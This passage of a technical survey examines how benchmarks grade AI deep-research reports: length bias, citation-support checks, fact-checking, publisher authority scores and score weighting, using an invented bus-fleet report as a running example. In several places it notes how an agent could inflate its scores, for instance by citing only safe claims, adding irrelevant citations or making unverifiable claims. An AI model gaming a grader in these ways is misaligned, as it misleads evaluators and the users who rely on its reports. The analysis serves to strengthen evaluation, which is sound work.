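Evidence from other kinds of text is mixed too. In *MMReview* (2025), language models scored longer scientific papers higher than human reviewers' judgments warranted. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), which uses general answers rather than research reports, three of five judges preferred answers with added filler, while a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter versions.

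### Tables and other formatting

*DeepResearch RewardBench* examined 52 wrong verdicts by three LLM judges on research reports. In four of them (7.7%), the judge mistook length or visual organisation for good content. Judges often gave credit for dense tables and precise numbers without considering whether the data were correct or traceable. A much more common error was judging reports by the wrong criteria, which occurred in 63.5% of the cases.

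The benchmark includes only reports whose lengths are within 10% of each other, so the judges had little opportunity to prefer the longer one. The low figure therefore doesn't show that length bias is rare.

*Judging the Judges* found that most AI judges of general answers strongly preferred text with headings, bullets and bold type to plain prose with the same content, whereas people had almost no preference. The result may differ for research reports, since headings are more useful in a 20-page text than in a short answer.

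### What benchmarks do about length

DeepResearch RewardBench removes web addresses before comparing reports' lengths, so that links don't inflate them. Matching reports by length makes comparisons fairer but excludes the choice between a short report and a long one, which users often face.

Ben Avraham and colleagues tell the judge not to reward length when it scores information density. The instruction is easy to add, but they don't test whether it works.

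Wang and colleagues adjust RubricAtlas scores for length after grading. Claude Opus 5.5 still came first with both judges. But in comparisons between reports of similar length, it won only 52% of the time, while GLM-5.3 won 60%. Which agent ranks first can therefore depend on how a benchmark controls for length, and graders should publish average report lengths alongside the scores.

### Grading with or without a reference report

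DeepResearch Bench scores readability, like its other dimensions, against a reference report. This can penalise a report that is organised differently but equally well. Writing Quality can be scored without a reference report.

Ben Avraham and colleagues compared the rankings from Writing Quality with those from DeepResearch Bench on 300 reports that six agents had written for 50 requests. The average rank correlation, Kendall's τ, was 0.6. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The six reports for each request make 15 pairs, so 0.6 means that the methods agree on 12 pairs and disagree on three.

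Ben Avraham and colleagues note that people who rank readability typically agree at 0.5 to 0.7, but no people graded reports for this test. Du and colleagues had checked DeepResearch Bench's scores against human judgments, but those scores come from a language model. If both judges score dense tables higher than readers would, this shared bias raises the correlation. The result shows that a grader can produce similar rankings without a reference, but not that either ranking matches what readers find clear.

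*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* compares LLM judges with human experts instead. The table shows how often the judges ranked two texts in the same order as the experts did, averaged over eight judge configurations.

| Texts | No aid | Reference only | Criteria only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench reports | 55% | 63% | 71% | 70% |
| Reports in their original format | 42% | 42% | 48% | 47% |
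| Scientific surveys, structure only | 55% | 61% | 62% | 49% |

Written criteria helped more than a reference in all three rows, and adding a reference on top of the criteria didn't help. The first two rows concern the quality of the whole report, so the third row, on surveys, is the closest test of presentation. The sharp drop on surveys when the judge had both criteria and a reference may be partly technical, because the surveys are very long and the researchers counted a verdict as wrong if the combined text exceeded the judge's limit.

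A grader of presentation can therefore probably do without a reference, provided that the criteria are specific.

### A procedure that doesn't count content twice

A grader can keep presentation separate from content by taking these steps:

1. Move every format, tone or length that the user requested to task compliance. Use software to count the words.
2. Test each remaining criterion by asking whether the verdict would change if the figures were wrong or the reasoning were weaker. If so, move the criterion to another group. In Writing Quality, information density would move to coverage and conceptual synthesis to analytical depth. Detail relevance would join the checks for digressions. The shallow bus report would then score 80.
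3. Write specific yes/no criteria for what is left, such as "each heading describes the section below it" and "the cost table states its units".
4. Give the judge the report as the user sees it, with its tables and figures in place.
5. Check for repetition separately. List the main points of each section, compare only the passages that share a point, and deduct for unnecessary repetition here but not under clarity.
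6. Try the criteria on altered copies of one report. Vague headings or shuffled sections should lower the presentation score, while a wrong price for the buses should leave it unchanged.

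## Checking that citations support the claims

A clear, well-organised report can still cite pages that don't support its claims, so benchmarks check each citation separately. They test only whether the page supports the claim, so a report can pass even if it repeats errors from the pages it cites.

Du and colleagues follow these steps in DeepResearch Bench, and DeepResearchGym and LiveResearchBench work in much the same way:

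1. Extract the claims from the report.
2. Pair each claim with the web address that the report cites for it.
3. Remove duplicates.
4. Fetch the text of each page.
5. Decide whether the text supports the claim.

### Extracting claims and finding their citations

Suppose the bus report contains the sentence "An electric bus that charges at night saves €16,000 a year, which covers most of its extra cost over 12 years." The cited page confirms the saving but doesn't give the extra cost. If the judge treats the sentence as one claim, the citation fails, but if it splits the sentence into one claim about the saving and another about the extra cost, the first passes.

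If a judge dropped the words "that charges at night" from a claim, it would check a broader claim than the report made. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) warn in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that inaccurate or incomplete claims compromise fact-checking results. For CompareDR, Wu and colleagues tell the judge to preserve every condition, date and qualification.

The citation for a claim may also be some distance from it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tells its human annotators to look in earlier sentences and paragraphs and in the source list at the end. The annotators compare each sentence with the notes that an agent's research components passed to its writing component. Each set of notes has its own numbering, so source 3 in one set may be a different page from source 3 in another.

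Some claims need no citation because they follow from a cited one. If the bus report cites a saving of €16,000 per bus, it can add that 30 buses would save €480,000. Han and colleagues trace a claim without a citation back through earlier claims to find its source. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, instead tests whether claims that have already passed the check imply the unsupported one. Both methods avoid penalising a report for simple arithmetic, but tracing claims back can be too lenient if it links a claim to a source the writer never meant to cite for it.

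### Removing duplicates

Du and colleagues merge statements that cite the same page for exactly the same fact. Otherwise, the bus report could earn credit three times for repeating the price of a charger. It can still earn credit all three times if it cites a different page each time.

Wang and colleagues group claims by page in LiveResearchBench for a different reason. Their judge has to open each page only once, so checking a long report takes much less work.

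### Pages that can't be fetched

A cited page may be unavailable because the agent invented the address, the publisher removed the page, or the site blocks automated readers. Only an invented address is clearly the agent's fault, and a failed download doesn't always show the cause.

Evaluations differ in how they treat citations that the judge can't check. LiveResearchBench counts an invalid link as an error. *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for research within companies that is separate from DRBench Pro, labels a claim unfactual if its source doesn't exist or if it has no citation. *Thomson* doesn't score sources that the judge can't retrieve. Wu and colleagues use the verdict "insufficient material" and tell the judge that a failed download doesn't contradict the claim.

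A report's accuracy score can change considerably depending on whether the benchmark counts citations to pages that won't open. For example, a report might have 20 citations, of which 15 support their claims, two don't, and three lead to pages that won't open. Its accuracy would be 75% if the benchmark counts those three as failures and 88% if it leaves them out.

*Thomson* leaves out citations to unavailable pages on the grounds that the agent couldn't have retrieved those pages either. But an agent that never read a page had no basis for citing it, which is a reason to penalize the citation. A grader could avoid choosing between the two by reporting the number of unavailable pages next to the score.

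### Deciding whether the page supports the claim

The judge may not read the whole page. In DRBench, software picks the five passages that seem most relevant to the claim and gives the judge only those. In LiveResearchBench, the judge first reads the title or the first few hundred tokens and stops if the page seems irrelevant to the task. Stopping early saves money, but if the task is about the cost of buses, the judge could reject council minutes that begin with parking fines and don't reach that topic until page 30.

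Du and colleagues allow only two verdicts, "support" and "not support". Fan and colleagues grade the strength of support from 0 to 2, and their judge's scores differed from human experts' scores by an average of 0.29. Wu and colleagues have a separate verdict for when a source backs only part of a claim. That verdict would suit the sentence about night charging.

Benchmarks also differ in how they treat claims with several citations. Suppose the bus report calculates the annual cost of electricity from a manufacturer's consumption figure and a supplier's tariff, and cites both pages. Neither page supports the result by itself. LiveResearchBench requires every cited page to support the claim, so it would count two errors. Wu and colleagues let the judge combine evidence from several pages, provided the judge doesn't fill in missing premises.

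People also find this checking difficult. In *DeepFact* (2026), specialists who checked claims from research reports without help judged 60.8% correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after several rounds of reviewing proposed corrections, so a single expert's verdict is a weak standard for testing an automatic judge.

Language models provide working links and relevant pages much more reliably than pages that support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scored these three criteria separately for 14 models. Among the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims, a weakness that averaging the three scores would mostly hide. Support also fell by about 42% on average in two leading models as the number of tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150.

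### FACT: citation accuracy and effective citations

Du and colleagues call their version of the procedure FACT, for "Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness". It produces two measures. Citation accuracy is the share of distinct pairs of claim and address in which the page supports the claim. If a report has *U* distinct pairs and the pages support *S* of them:

$$\text{Citation accuracy} = \frac{S}{U}$$

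Effective citations per task is the average of *S* across all tasks. The table gives 2025 results for systems that newer ones have since replaced. The last column is an estimate based on the other two.

| System | Effective citations per task | Citation accuracy | Unsupported citations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 111.21 | 81.44% | about 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 40.79 | 77.96% | about 12 |
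| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 32.48 | 93.68% | about 2 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 31.26 | 90.24% | about 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 8.15 | 83.59% | about 2 |

Gemini's reports had more than three times as many effective citations as Perplexity's, but also about seven times as many unsupported citations. Gemini might suit a reader who wants leads to follow up, but Perplexity would be safer for someone with no time to check them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an ordinary language model with a search tool, did slightly better than Perplexity's agent on both measures.

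The count of effective citations favours long reports, as coverage scores do. It also gives a citation for the price of a bus the same credit as one for the founding date of its manufacturer, even if only the price is relevant to the report.

A more serious limitation is that FACT ignores claims without a citation, a flaw *DeepResearchEval* also criticises in other benchmarks. An agent could score 100% for accuracy by citing sources for only its three safest claims.

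### Citation Integrity: a worked example

Ben Avraham and colleagues include uncited claims in DREAM by combining two shares. Claim attribution is the share of checkable claims that have a citation, and citation support, which they call "citation faithfulness", is the share of cited claims that the source supports:

$$A = \frac{\text{cited claims}}{\text{checkable claims}} \qquad F = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{cited claims}}$$

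Citation Integrity is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$CI = \frac{2AF}{A + F}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so a report needs both to score well. Suppose two reports on the buses each make 40 checkable claims:

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited claims | 24 | 8 |
| Supported claims | 21 | 8 |
| Claim attribution | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Citation support | 0.875 | 1.00 |
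| Citation Integrity | 0.71 | 0.33 |

Report B scores higher on accuracy because all eight of its citations support their claims. Report A scores higher on Citation Integrity. That seems right for a council that wants to check the figures, because 32 of Report B's 40 claims have no source.

However, adding bad citations can raise a report's Citation Integrity score. If Report B attached irrelevant pages to ten of its uncited claims, its claim attribution would rise from 0.20 to 0.45 and its citation support would fall from 1.00 to 0.44. Its Citation Integrity would rise from 0.33 to 0.45, even though the report had become more misleading. If it attached irrelevant pages to all 32 uncited claims, its score would be 0.33, the same as with no bad citations.

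Agents may already cite too much. *ReportBench* (2025), which tests them on academic surveys, lists over-citation among their remaining problems. A grader who uses Citation Integrity should therefore publish the scores for its two parts as well.

### Cited claims and all claims

*Beyond Single-shot Writing*, a January 2026 study of how agents revise their reports, also has two measures. "Citation faithfulness" is the share of cited claims that their sources support, as in DREAM. "Claim groundedness" is the share of all claims that their cited sources support. In the worked example, groundedness would be 0.53 for Report A and 0.20 for Report B. Adding irrelevant citations to Report B would lower its faithfulness and leave its groundedness unchanged.

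The table shows how four agents' first drafts scored on ResearchRubrics tasks. Dividing groundedness by faithfulness gives a rough estimate of the share of claims that have a citation.

| Agent | Cited claims supported | All claims supported | Claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 72.5% | 39.7% | about 55% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 71.7% | 56.4% | about 79% |
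| DR Tulu | 64.7% | 46.3% | about 72% |
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 63.6% | 28.8% | about 45% |

LangChain's and Perplexity's agents score almost the same when only cited claims are counted, but Perplexity's leads by nearly 17 points when all claims are counted. OpenAI's agent scores close to DR Tulu on cited claims but far below it on all claims, mainly because it leaves more than half of its claims uncited.

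When groundedness is 28.8%, the other claims may still be true. Some may lack a citation, and others may follow from a cited claim elsewhere in the report.

### Citation association and accuracy in LiveResearchBench

LiveResearchBench also checks citations, but it counts errors instead of calculating shares. For "citation association", a report starts with 100 points and loses some for each missing or misplaced citation. Its two LLM judges together agreed with people 85.9% of the time.

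This measure resembles claim attribution, but it penalizes long reports more. A 40-page report that supplies citations for nine in ten claims has more missing citations than a four-page report that does so at the same rate. OpenAI's o3 agent, which writes very long reports, scored only 30.9. Length may have contributed to the low score, although Wang and colleagues also found that the agent often left key facts uncited.

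For "citation accuracy", a judge with web access sorts errors into invalid links, irrelevant links and unsupported claims. Wang and colleagues applied this check to three systems with strong results on the other measures. These are the average numbers of errors per report on market analyses:

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Grok-4 Deep Research | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 43.8 | 61.5 | 68.4 |
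| Invalid links | 11.1 | 6.3 | 11.9 |
| Irrelevant links | 10.1 | 6.4 | 11.6 |
| Total | 65.0 | 74.2 | 91.9 |

Open Deep Research scored higher than GPT-5 on citation association, 77.2 to 69.0, but made more errors in citation accuracy. A system that attaches a source to nearly every claim may still choose the wrong sources.

The error totals depend on how the benchmark counts. An irrelevant page counts as one error even if ten claims cite it, while a relevant page that supports none of the ten counts as ten errors. A claim with five unsuitable sources also adds five errors. Because the totals don't show how many citations each report contained, a system with more errors may just have cited more.

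Shares are therefore better for comparing agents whose reports differ in length. Error counts are more useful to someone who has to correct a report, especially when they separate dead links from claims that the source doesn't support.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar pair of measures, provenance coverage and provenance soundness. It also proposes measuring the effort a reader needs to check a report, because tracing a claim to the right passage can take longer than reading the report. If the bus report cites a 200-page transport plan without a page number, the citation may be accurate but of little help to the council.

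### ClaimProbe: citation errors that report scores miss

Revising a report can improve its presentation while making its citations much worse. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* asked agents to reflect on their reports and revise them, without telling them what to change. On the ResearchRubrics tasks, the share of cited claims in Perplexity's reports that were supported by their sources fell from 71.7% to 16.1%. The reports' presentation score rose by 4.6 points, and their coverage score fell by only 5.2.

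Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, introduced an audit called ClaimProbe to detect such failures. It divides a report into claims and compares them with the evidence that the agent retrieved. It measures four things:

- hallucination, or claims without a basis in the evidence
- misattribution, or claims that cite the wrong source
- citation hygiene, or whether the citations are in good order
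- necessary-fact recall, or how many of the essential facts in the evidence reach the report

Comparing the report with all the retrieved evidence helps show whether a claim or only its citation is wrong. Suppose the bus report says that a charger costs €40,000 and cites a page that doesn't mention chargers. If another page the agent read gives this price, only the citation needs correcting. If no page does, the agent probably invented the figure. FACT would label both cases "not support". Measuring recall also reveals omissions, which no citation check can find. For example, the agent may have read about a closed grant and left it out of the report.

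Wu found that strong systems can omit key evidence and misattribute claims even when their rubric scores remain stable, so anyone who looked only at those scores would miss these problems.

Reports of similar overall quality can differ greatly in factual accuracy and coverage, as an experiment with a new writing component, ClaimWriter, shows. ClaimWriter extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline based on the user's request, and drafts each section from claims that remain linked to their sources. Wu put it into three existing deep-research systems and changed nothing else. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and recall of necessary facts rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, while overall report quality stayed largely the same.

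Because only the writer changed, many of the original errors must have arisen during writing rather than searching. Without this result, a developer who saw a low citation score might have tried to improve the search instead. The size of the improvement may be overstated, because Wu designed both the audit and the writer around claims and their sources. Testing with FACT or Citation Integrity would show whether a similar gain appears on other measures.

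Rubric scores miss these errors partly because of how judges read reports. DeepResearch Bench removes citation formatting before the judge scores a report's quality. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro came second for quality among 12 language models with search tools, although only 39.36% of its citations were accurate. Wang and colleagues' RubricAtlas includes a rule on factual and citation accuracy, but its judge has no web access, so it can catch only errors that are visible in the text or contradict common knowledge.

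Tests on other kinds of text gave similar results. In an experiment described in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers inserted clinically meaningful errors into medical answers. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was no change in the rubric score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the original answer always scores higher, the best benchmark reached only 0.599.

Auditing claims can also change which system ranks first. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), which has 230 financial questions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first on rubric scores alone. It lost 7.58 points for hallucinated claims and fell to fourth, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first.

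## Checking that the claims are true and the sources trustworthy

A claim can match its source and still be false, because the source may be wrong or out of date. Suppose the bus report tells the council that a national grant pays half the price of an electric bus, and cites a ministry page that gives this figure. If the ministry has since closed the grant without updating the page, the claim still matches its source, but the council will plan for money it can't get. A grader therefore also has to check whether the claim is true and whether the publisher is reliable.

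### The corruption test

To test what a citation check misses, Ben Avraham and colleagues assembled 15 pairs of claims by hand. Each pair has a true claim and a plausible false one, both with a page that supports them. In one pair, the true claim is that criminal activity makes up less than 1% of cryptocurrency transactions. The false claim, which cites a 2019 study, is that it makes up 46% of bitcoin transactions.

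The researchers then graded batches of 15 claims, replacing more and more of the true claims with their false counterparts. FACT, the citation check from DeepResearch Bench, stayed at about 100% even when all the claims were false. Factuality, the researchers' own measure, fell almost in a straight line as the share of false claims rose.

FACT's result follows from the design, since the researchers chose pages that support the false claims. Factuality's result is more informative. It detected the errors, but they were fairly easy to detect because many are famous myths that plenty of web pages correct, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. A wrong price for a depot charger would probably be harder to detect, because no article has been written to correct it.

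The test also doesn't cover extracting claims from reports, because the researchers fed the claims directly into both measures. And a few of the "false" claims are cautious enough to defend. One is that electric cars "may increase emissions" because of the energy needed to make their batteries.

### Factuality, step by step

Factuality ignores the report's citations and looks for evidence on the web:

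1. A language model picks the 30 factual claims that matter most to the user's question. It knows the date, so it can interpret phrases such as "current status".
2. For each claim, the model writes several neutral search queries. To check whether inflation fell to 2%, it searches for the current inflation rate, because a search for "inflation dropped to 2%" would favour pages that agree.
3. The model goes through the results in two separate passes, one for passages that confirm the claim and one for passages that contradict it.
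4. A judge reads both sets of passages and chooses one of four verdicts: supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

The separate passes would help with the closed grant. The old ministry page would turn up as supporting evidence, but the second pass could find the announcement that the grant had ended.

With *s* supported, *p* partially supported and *c* contradicted claims, the score is:

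$$F = \frac{s + 0.5\,p}{s + p + c}$$

The formula leaves out unverifiable claims, so a report can have many of them without losing points. The table compares two invented reports on the buses, each with 30 claims.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 25 | 5 |
| Contradicted | 5 | 1 |
| Unverifiable | 0 | 24 |
| Factuality | 83% | 83% |
| Supported claims as a share of all 30 | 83% | 17% |

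The reports get the same score, although the judge could confirm only five of Report B's claims. One reason to leave the others out is that a failed search doesn't make a claim false, and some facts about the town's buses may exist only in the council's files. But an agent could raise its score by replacing precise claims with obscure ones that nobody can check. Publishing the share of unverifiable claims next to the score would expose this.

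The three open-source agents that Ben Avraham and colleagues graded on reasoning scored 58.2 (Smolagents), 55.1 (Tongyi) and 44.6 (LangChain) on Factuality. When two other judge models repeated the grading on DeepResearch Bench tasks, no agent's score varied by more than about 4 points. This shows the measure is fairly stable across judge models, but the researchers did not compare its results on real reports with human fact-checkers' verdicts.

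### Checking statements throughout the report

Thirty claims may be only a fraction of those in a long report. The fact-checker in *DeepResearchEval* instead splits the report into segments and extracts every statement that involves something checkable, such as a number, date, event or person. An agent running on GPT-5-mini then searches the web for each statement, whether or not the report cites a source. The agent also receives the surrounding segment and the user's request, so it can identify what a short statement refers to.

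Each statement gets the verdict "right", "wrong" or "unknown", and the score is the share of all statements that are right. Unknown statements therefore lower the score. The table shows averages per report for six of the nine systems tested in 2025. The last column recalculates the score using Factuality's rule, which leaves out unknown statements.

| System | Statements | Wrong | Unknown | Right, of all statements | Right, without unknowns |
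|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82.3% | 95.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 87.0 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 76.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76.4% | 91.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 76.2% | 92.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 60.7% | 85.0% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 61.3 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 58.9% | 79.9% |

Counting unknown statements as failures barely changes the order of the systems, but it makes their reports look less reliable. Perplexity's failure rate is 41% when unknown statements count and 20% when they don't. All nine systems made more unknown statements than wrong ones, so a grader's treatment of the unknown ones affects the score more than the errors do.

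Perplexity's result also contrasts with its 90% citation accuracy when Du and colleagues tested it with FACT. The two evaluations used different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a report can have accurate citations and still contain many statements that a search can't confirm.

Checking every claim has a disadvantage too, because trivial facts earn as much as important ones, as they do in FACT's count of effective citations. An agent can therefore raise its score by including facts that are easy to confirm. Factuality avoids this by checking only the most important claims, but it depends on a model to judge which claims those are.

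To validate the automatic fact-checker, four experts labelled 80 statements. Their labels matched its verdicts in 73% of cases. One expert then re-examined 20 of the disagreements with help from GPT-5.2 and agreed with the fact-checker on 14. If the verdicts that matched the experts' labels were all correct, the fact-checker was right about nine times in ten.

This is encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody re-examined the statements on which the experts and the fact-checker agreed, so any errors they shared remain. The expert's assistant also came from the same company as the fact-checker's model. And because the researchers combined "wrong" and "unknown" for the comparison, the result doesn't show whether the fact-checker can tell a false statement from one it failed to confirm.

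### Tracing uncited claims to earlier sources

DEER's verification covers the whole report too, but it uses the report's own sources instead of a new search. Han and colleagues sort claims into six types, illustrated here with the bus report:

| Type | Relation to a source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | "A depot charger costs €40,000," with a link |
| B | Relies on a source cited earlier in the same section | "This price includes installation." |
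| C | Relies on a source cited in an earlier section | "Ten chargers would cost €400,000." |
| D | Sums up the report | "The report has compared two fleets." |
| E | Needs no source | "An electric bus has no exhaust pipe." |
| F | Needs a source but has none | "The chargers will last 20 years." |

For claims of types B and C, a language model finds the earlier sentence that the claim depends on and uses that sentence's citation. A judge then checks claims of types A, B and C against the linked pages. If the model has chosen the wrong citation, the page will probably not support the claim, so the error lowers the report's score but doesn't lead the judge to accept a false claim.

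The share of these claims that the pages support is called "claim factuality". The name is misleading because the judge checks claims only against the pages that the report cites, so the false claims in the corruption test would presumably have passed. The measure also can't assess claims of type F. In an example from their conference slides, Han and colleagues mark the claim that certain solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane as "not verifiable" because the report gives no source, although a web search might settle the question in minutes. Such claims lower a separate score for evidence coverage, which is the share of all claims that are of types A, B and C.

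Han and colleagues tested each stage against human annotators. With the settings they chose, the model found about 91% of the claims that the annotators had found in two reports. Tracing claims back to their sources worked less well. On 131 claims of types B and C, 71% of the citations the model recovered were correct on average, and it recovered 74% of those it should have. Collecting all citations from a window of five sentences around the claim gave 68% and 80%, so the model was only slightly more precise and missed more sources.

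For the final stage, two people independently judged whether the cited sources supported each of 100 claims. Their agreement was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussion, they labelled 82 claims as supported and five as not supported. The other 13 presumably cited pages that wouldn't open. The automatic judge matched 77.0% of the 87 labels, while a judge that always answered "supported" would have matched 94%. Because only five claims lacked support, the automatic judge must have wrongly rejected good citations in at least 15 of its 20 errors.

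Because five unsupported claims were too few, the researchers created more by reversing the meaning of supported claims or changing their numbers. Accuracy on this larger set was 88.5%. The judge therefore seems good at catching altered figures, but it is probably too strict with accurate claims, and the test doesn't cover subtler faults such as a missing condition.

| | Factuality, Ben Avraham and colleagues | *DeepResearchEval* | DEER, Han and colleagues |
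|---|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | The 30 most important | All with checkable details | All that have a source in the report |
| Evidence | Web search | Web search | The report's cited pages |
| Claims without any source | Checked | Checked | Left out |
| Claims that the evidence can't settle | Left out | Count against the report | Count against the report |

### Scoring the publishers

None of these three checks asks who published the evidence. For this, DREAM has a measure called Domain Authoritativeness. Software reduces each cited address to its domain, so that an article in the journal *Nature* becomes nature.com, and a language model rates the domain from 1 to 10:

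- 9–10 for government agencies and leading academic institutions
- 7–8 for established news organisations
- 4–6 for general commercial sites
- 1–3 for social media and unverified blogs

The score is the average rating of the domains the report cites, and each domain counts once however often the report cites it. If the bus report cites a ministry (rated 10) for one claim and a blog (rated 2) for 20 others, it scores 6 out of 10, the same as if it cited both equally often.

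The measure also gives odd results when agents rarely cite anything. Smolagents scored 9.4 out of 100 on DeepResearch Bench tasks. A report that cites only the worst domains would score 10, so reports without citations must count as zero. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same agent scored 60.7. Ben Avraham and colleagues don't explain the jump, but the two judges may have differed in what they counted as a citation. A low score can mean poor sources or hardly any sources, so a grader should report the two separately.

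Han and colleagues measure sources in several ways in DEER. "Reference reliability" is the share of used references that are both reliable and support a claim. If the bus report uses ten pages, and eight come from reliable publishers but only five of those eight support its claims, its reference reliability is 50%. An average of domain ratings would give it credit for all eight. "Reference reproducibility" is the share of pages that the software could open.

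### Measuring diversity

A report can use only good publishers and still lean too heavily on one of them. For this, DEER borrows the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If a report has *N* references and reference *i* receives a share *sᵢ* of the citations, the index and the resulting score are:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2 \qquad \text{Diversity} = 10 \times \left(1 - \frac{H - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}\right)$$

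Suppose the bus report has four references and 20 citations. If each reference is cited five times, *H* is 0.25 and diversity is 10. If a manufacturer's brochure is cited 17 times and the other three references once each, *H* rises to 0.73 and diversity falls to 3.6.

The formula measures only how evenly the report spreads its citations. Two references with ten citations each would also score 10, which is why DEER counts references separately. The formula also can't detect when four news articles repeat the same press release. An uneven spread is sometimes right. If the best data on driving ranges come from one public trial, the report should cite that trial repeatedly, not add weaker sources for balance.

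### Lists of trusted links

A reputable domain doesn't guarantee that a particular page is reliable. In the corruption test, the false claim that cracking knuckles wears away cartilage cites a page on the domain of the US National Institutes of Health, which also hosts papers by outside researchers. The claim that NASA staged the moon landings cites *Time*, presumably an article that describes the conspiracy theory without endorsing it. The true claim about the shape of the Earth, by contrast, cites Wikipedia.

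Domain ratings can still show that an agent habitually relies on poor outlets. Other false claims in the test cite a creationist organisation, a homeopathy research body and a personal blog about climate, and a rating would probably have flagged these sources without anyone checking the claims. Domain ratings are therefore more useful for comparing agents over many reports than for deciding whether to trust a single citation.

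*DR. BENCH* (2025), a different benchmark from DRBench despite the similar name, addresses the objection by naming particular pages. For each of its 214 tasks, experts list trusted links, which must be official or otherwise authoritative and contain original information needed for the answer. Forums and blogs don't qualify. A report earns a bonus for citing these exact pages and a smaller one for citing other pages on the same sites:

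$$\text{Boost} = 1 + 0.2\left(0.7 \times \frac{\text{exact matches}}{\text{trusted links}} + 0.3 \times \frac{\text{site matches}}{\text{citations} + 1}\right)$$

The benchmark multiplies the report's other scores by this boost. Suppose experts list five links for the bus task, and a report with 20 citations includes one of them and six other pages from the same sites. The report's boost is 1.045, so its total score rises by 4.5%.

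That would beat all 13 systems tested. The maximum boost is 1.2, but average boosts ranged only from 1.003 for GPT-4.1 to 1.038 for GPT-5, so good sources had very little effect on the ranking. The agents may still have used good sources despite these low averages, since a report gets no credit for an equally good page that the experts didn't list. Matching links also doesn't test whether the report represents the page correctly.

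Lists also need maintenance because pages move. *DR. BENCH* asks experts for stable links, and its creators plan regular checks and saved copies. Giving partial credit for the right site reduces the effect of a changed address, but it brings back some of the weakness of domain ratings.

### When support, truth and authority conflict

Citation support, truth and authority can each point in a different direction. These invented claims from the bus report show the combinations that matter most:

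| Claim | Cited source | Page supports it? | True? | Reliable publisher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A national grant pays half the price of each bus." | Ministry page from before the grant closed | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Bus batteries last only three years." | Blog by a diesel dealer | Yes | No | No |
| "The supplier has delayed deliveries until March." | Social media post by an employee | Yes | Yes | No |
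| "A full charge takes four hours." | Official statistics that don't cover charging | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Electric buses never need new brakes." | Ministry guide that explains when to replace them | No | No | Yes |

The claim about the grant is the most dangerous because it passes two of the three checks and the council has little reason to doubt a ministry. Only a search beyond the cited page would reveal the error. The claim about batteries would also pass a citation check, but a low domain rating gives the grader a reason to look further.

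The claims about deliveries and charging are true, so the report should keep them but cite better sources. A grader who deducted points only for false claims would miss the poor sourcing, and the council would have no good way to confirm either claim. Anyone who opens the guide can see that it doesn't support the claim about brakes, but a domain rating would still raise the report's score for citing it.

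Real agents can also score well on one measure and badly on another. In the tests by Ben Avraham and colleagues, LangChain's agent scored 85.1 for authority, which rates the publishers of the cited sources. This was by far the highest authority score, but the agent had the lowest score for Factuality, and its sources supported only about 10–20% of the claims that cited them. Smolagents had the highest Factuality score but only 18.0 for authority, largely because it rarely cited anything.

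Truth is the most important of the three, but a grader can't measure it independently of authority, because the evidence for it also comes from publishers. Suppose a neighbouring town's bus operator publishes a new winter range of 310 km, while dozens of older articles give 200 km. If the bus report cites the new figure, a fact-checker that finds mostly old articles could label it "contradicted". Factuality's published steps don't include weighing evidence by date or publisher, so a judge should have explicit instructions to do so. A person should also review any important claim on which the cited page and the search results disagree.

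## Weighting the criteria and combining the scores

After scoring a report on each dimension, a grader still has to combine the scores into an overall verdict. Two graders who agree on every score can rank the same reports differently if they weight the dimensions differently or use different rules to combine the scores.

### RACE, step by step

Du and colleagues call the scoring method of DeepResearch Bench RACE. It covers comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, and works like this:

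1. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the request and proposes a weight for each dimension. It repeats this several times, and the average of its proposals becomes the final weight.
2. Within each dimension, the judge writes criteria for the task and gives them weights that add up to 1.
3. The judge reads the report and the reference report together and scores both on every criterion.
4. For each report, the criterion scores give a weighted average for each dimension, and the dimensions give a weighted total.
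5. The final score divides the report's total by the sum of the two totals.

With *T* for the report's total and *R* for the reference's:

$$S = \frac{T}{T + R}$$

A report that equals the reference scores 0.5, which the benchmark publishes as 50.

Averaging several proposed sets of weights reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a consistent mistake. If the judge always gives readability too little weight, it will do so even for a report that busy councillors have to read in an evening.

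### When the weights decide the winner

Suppose two agents write reports on the buses, and the judge gives these scores out of 10:

| Dimension | Judge's weight | Report A | Report B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
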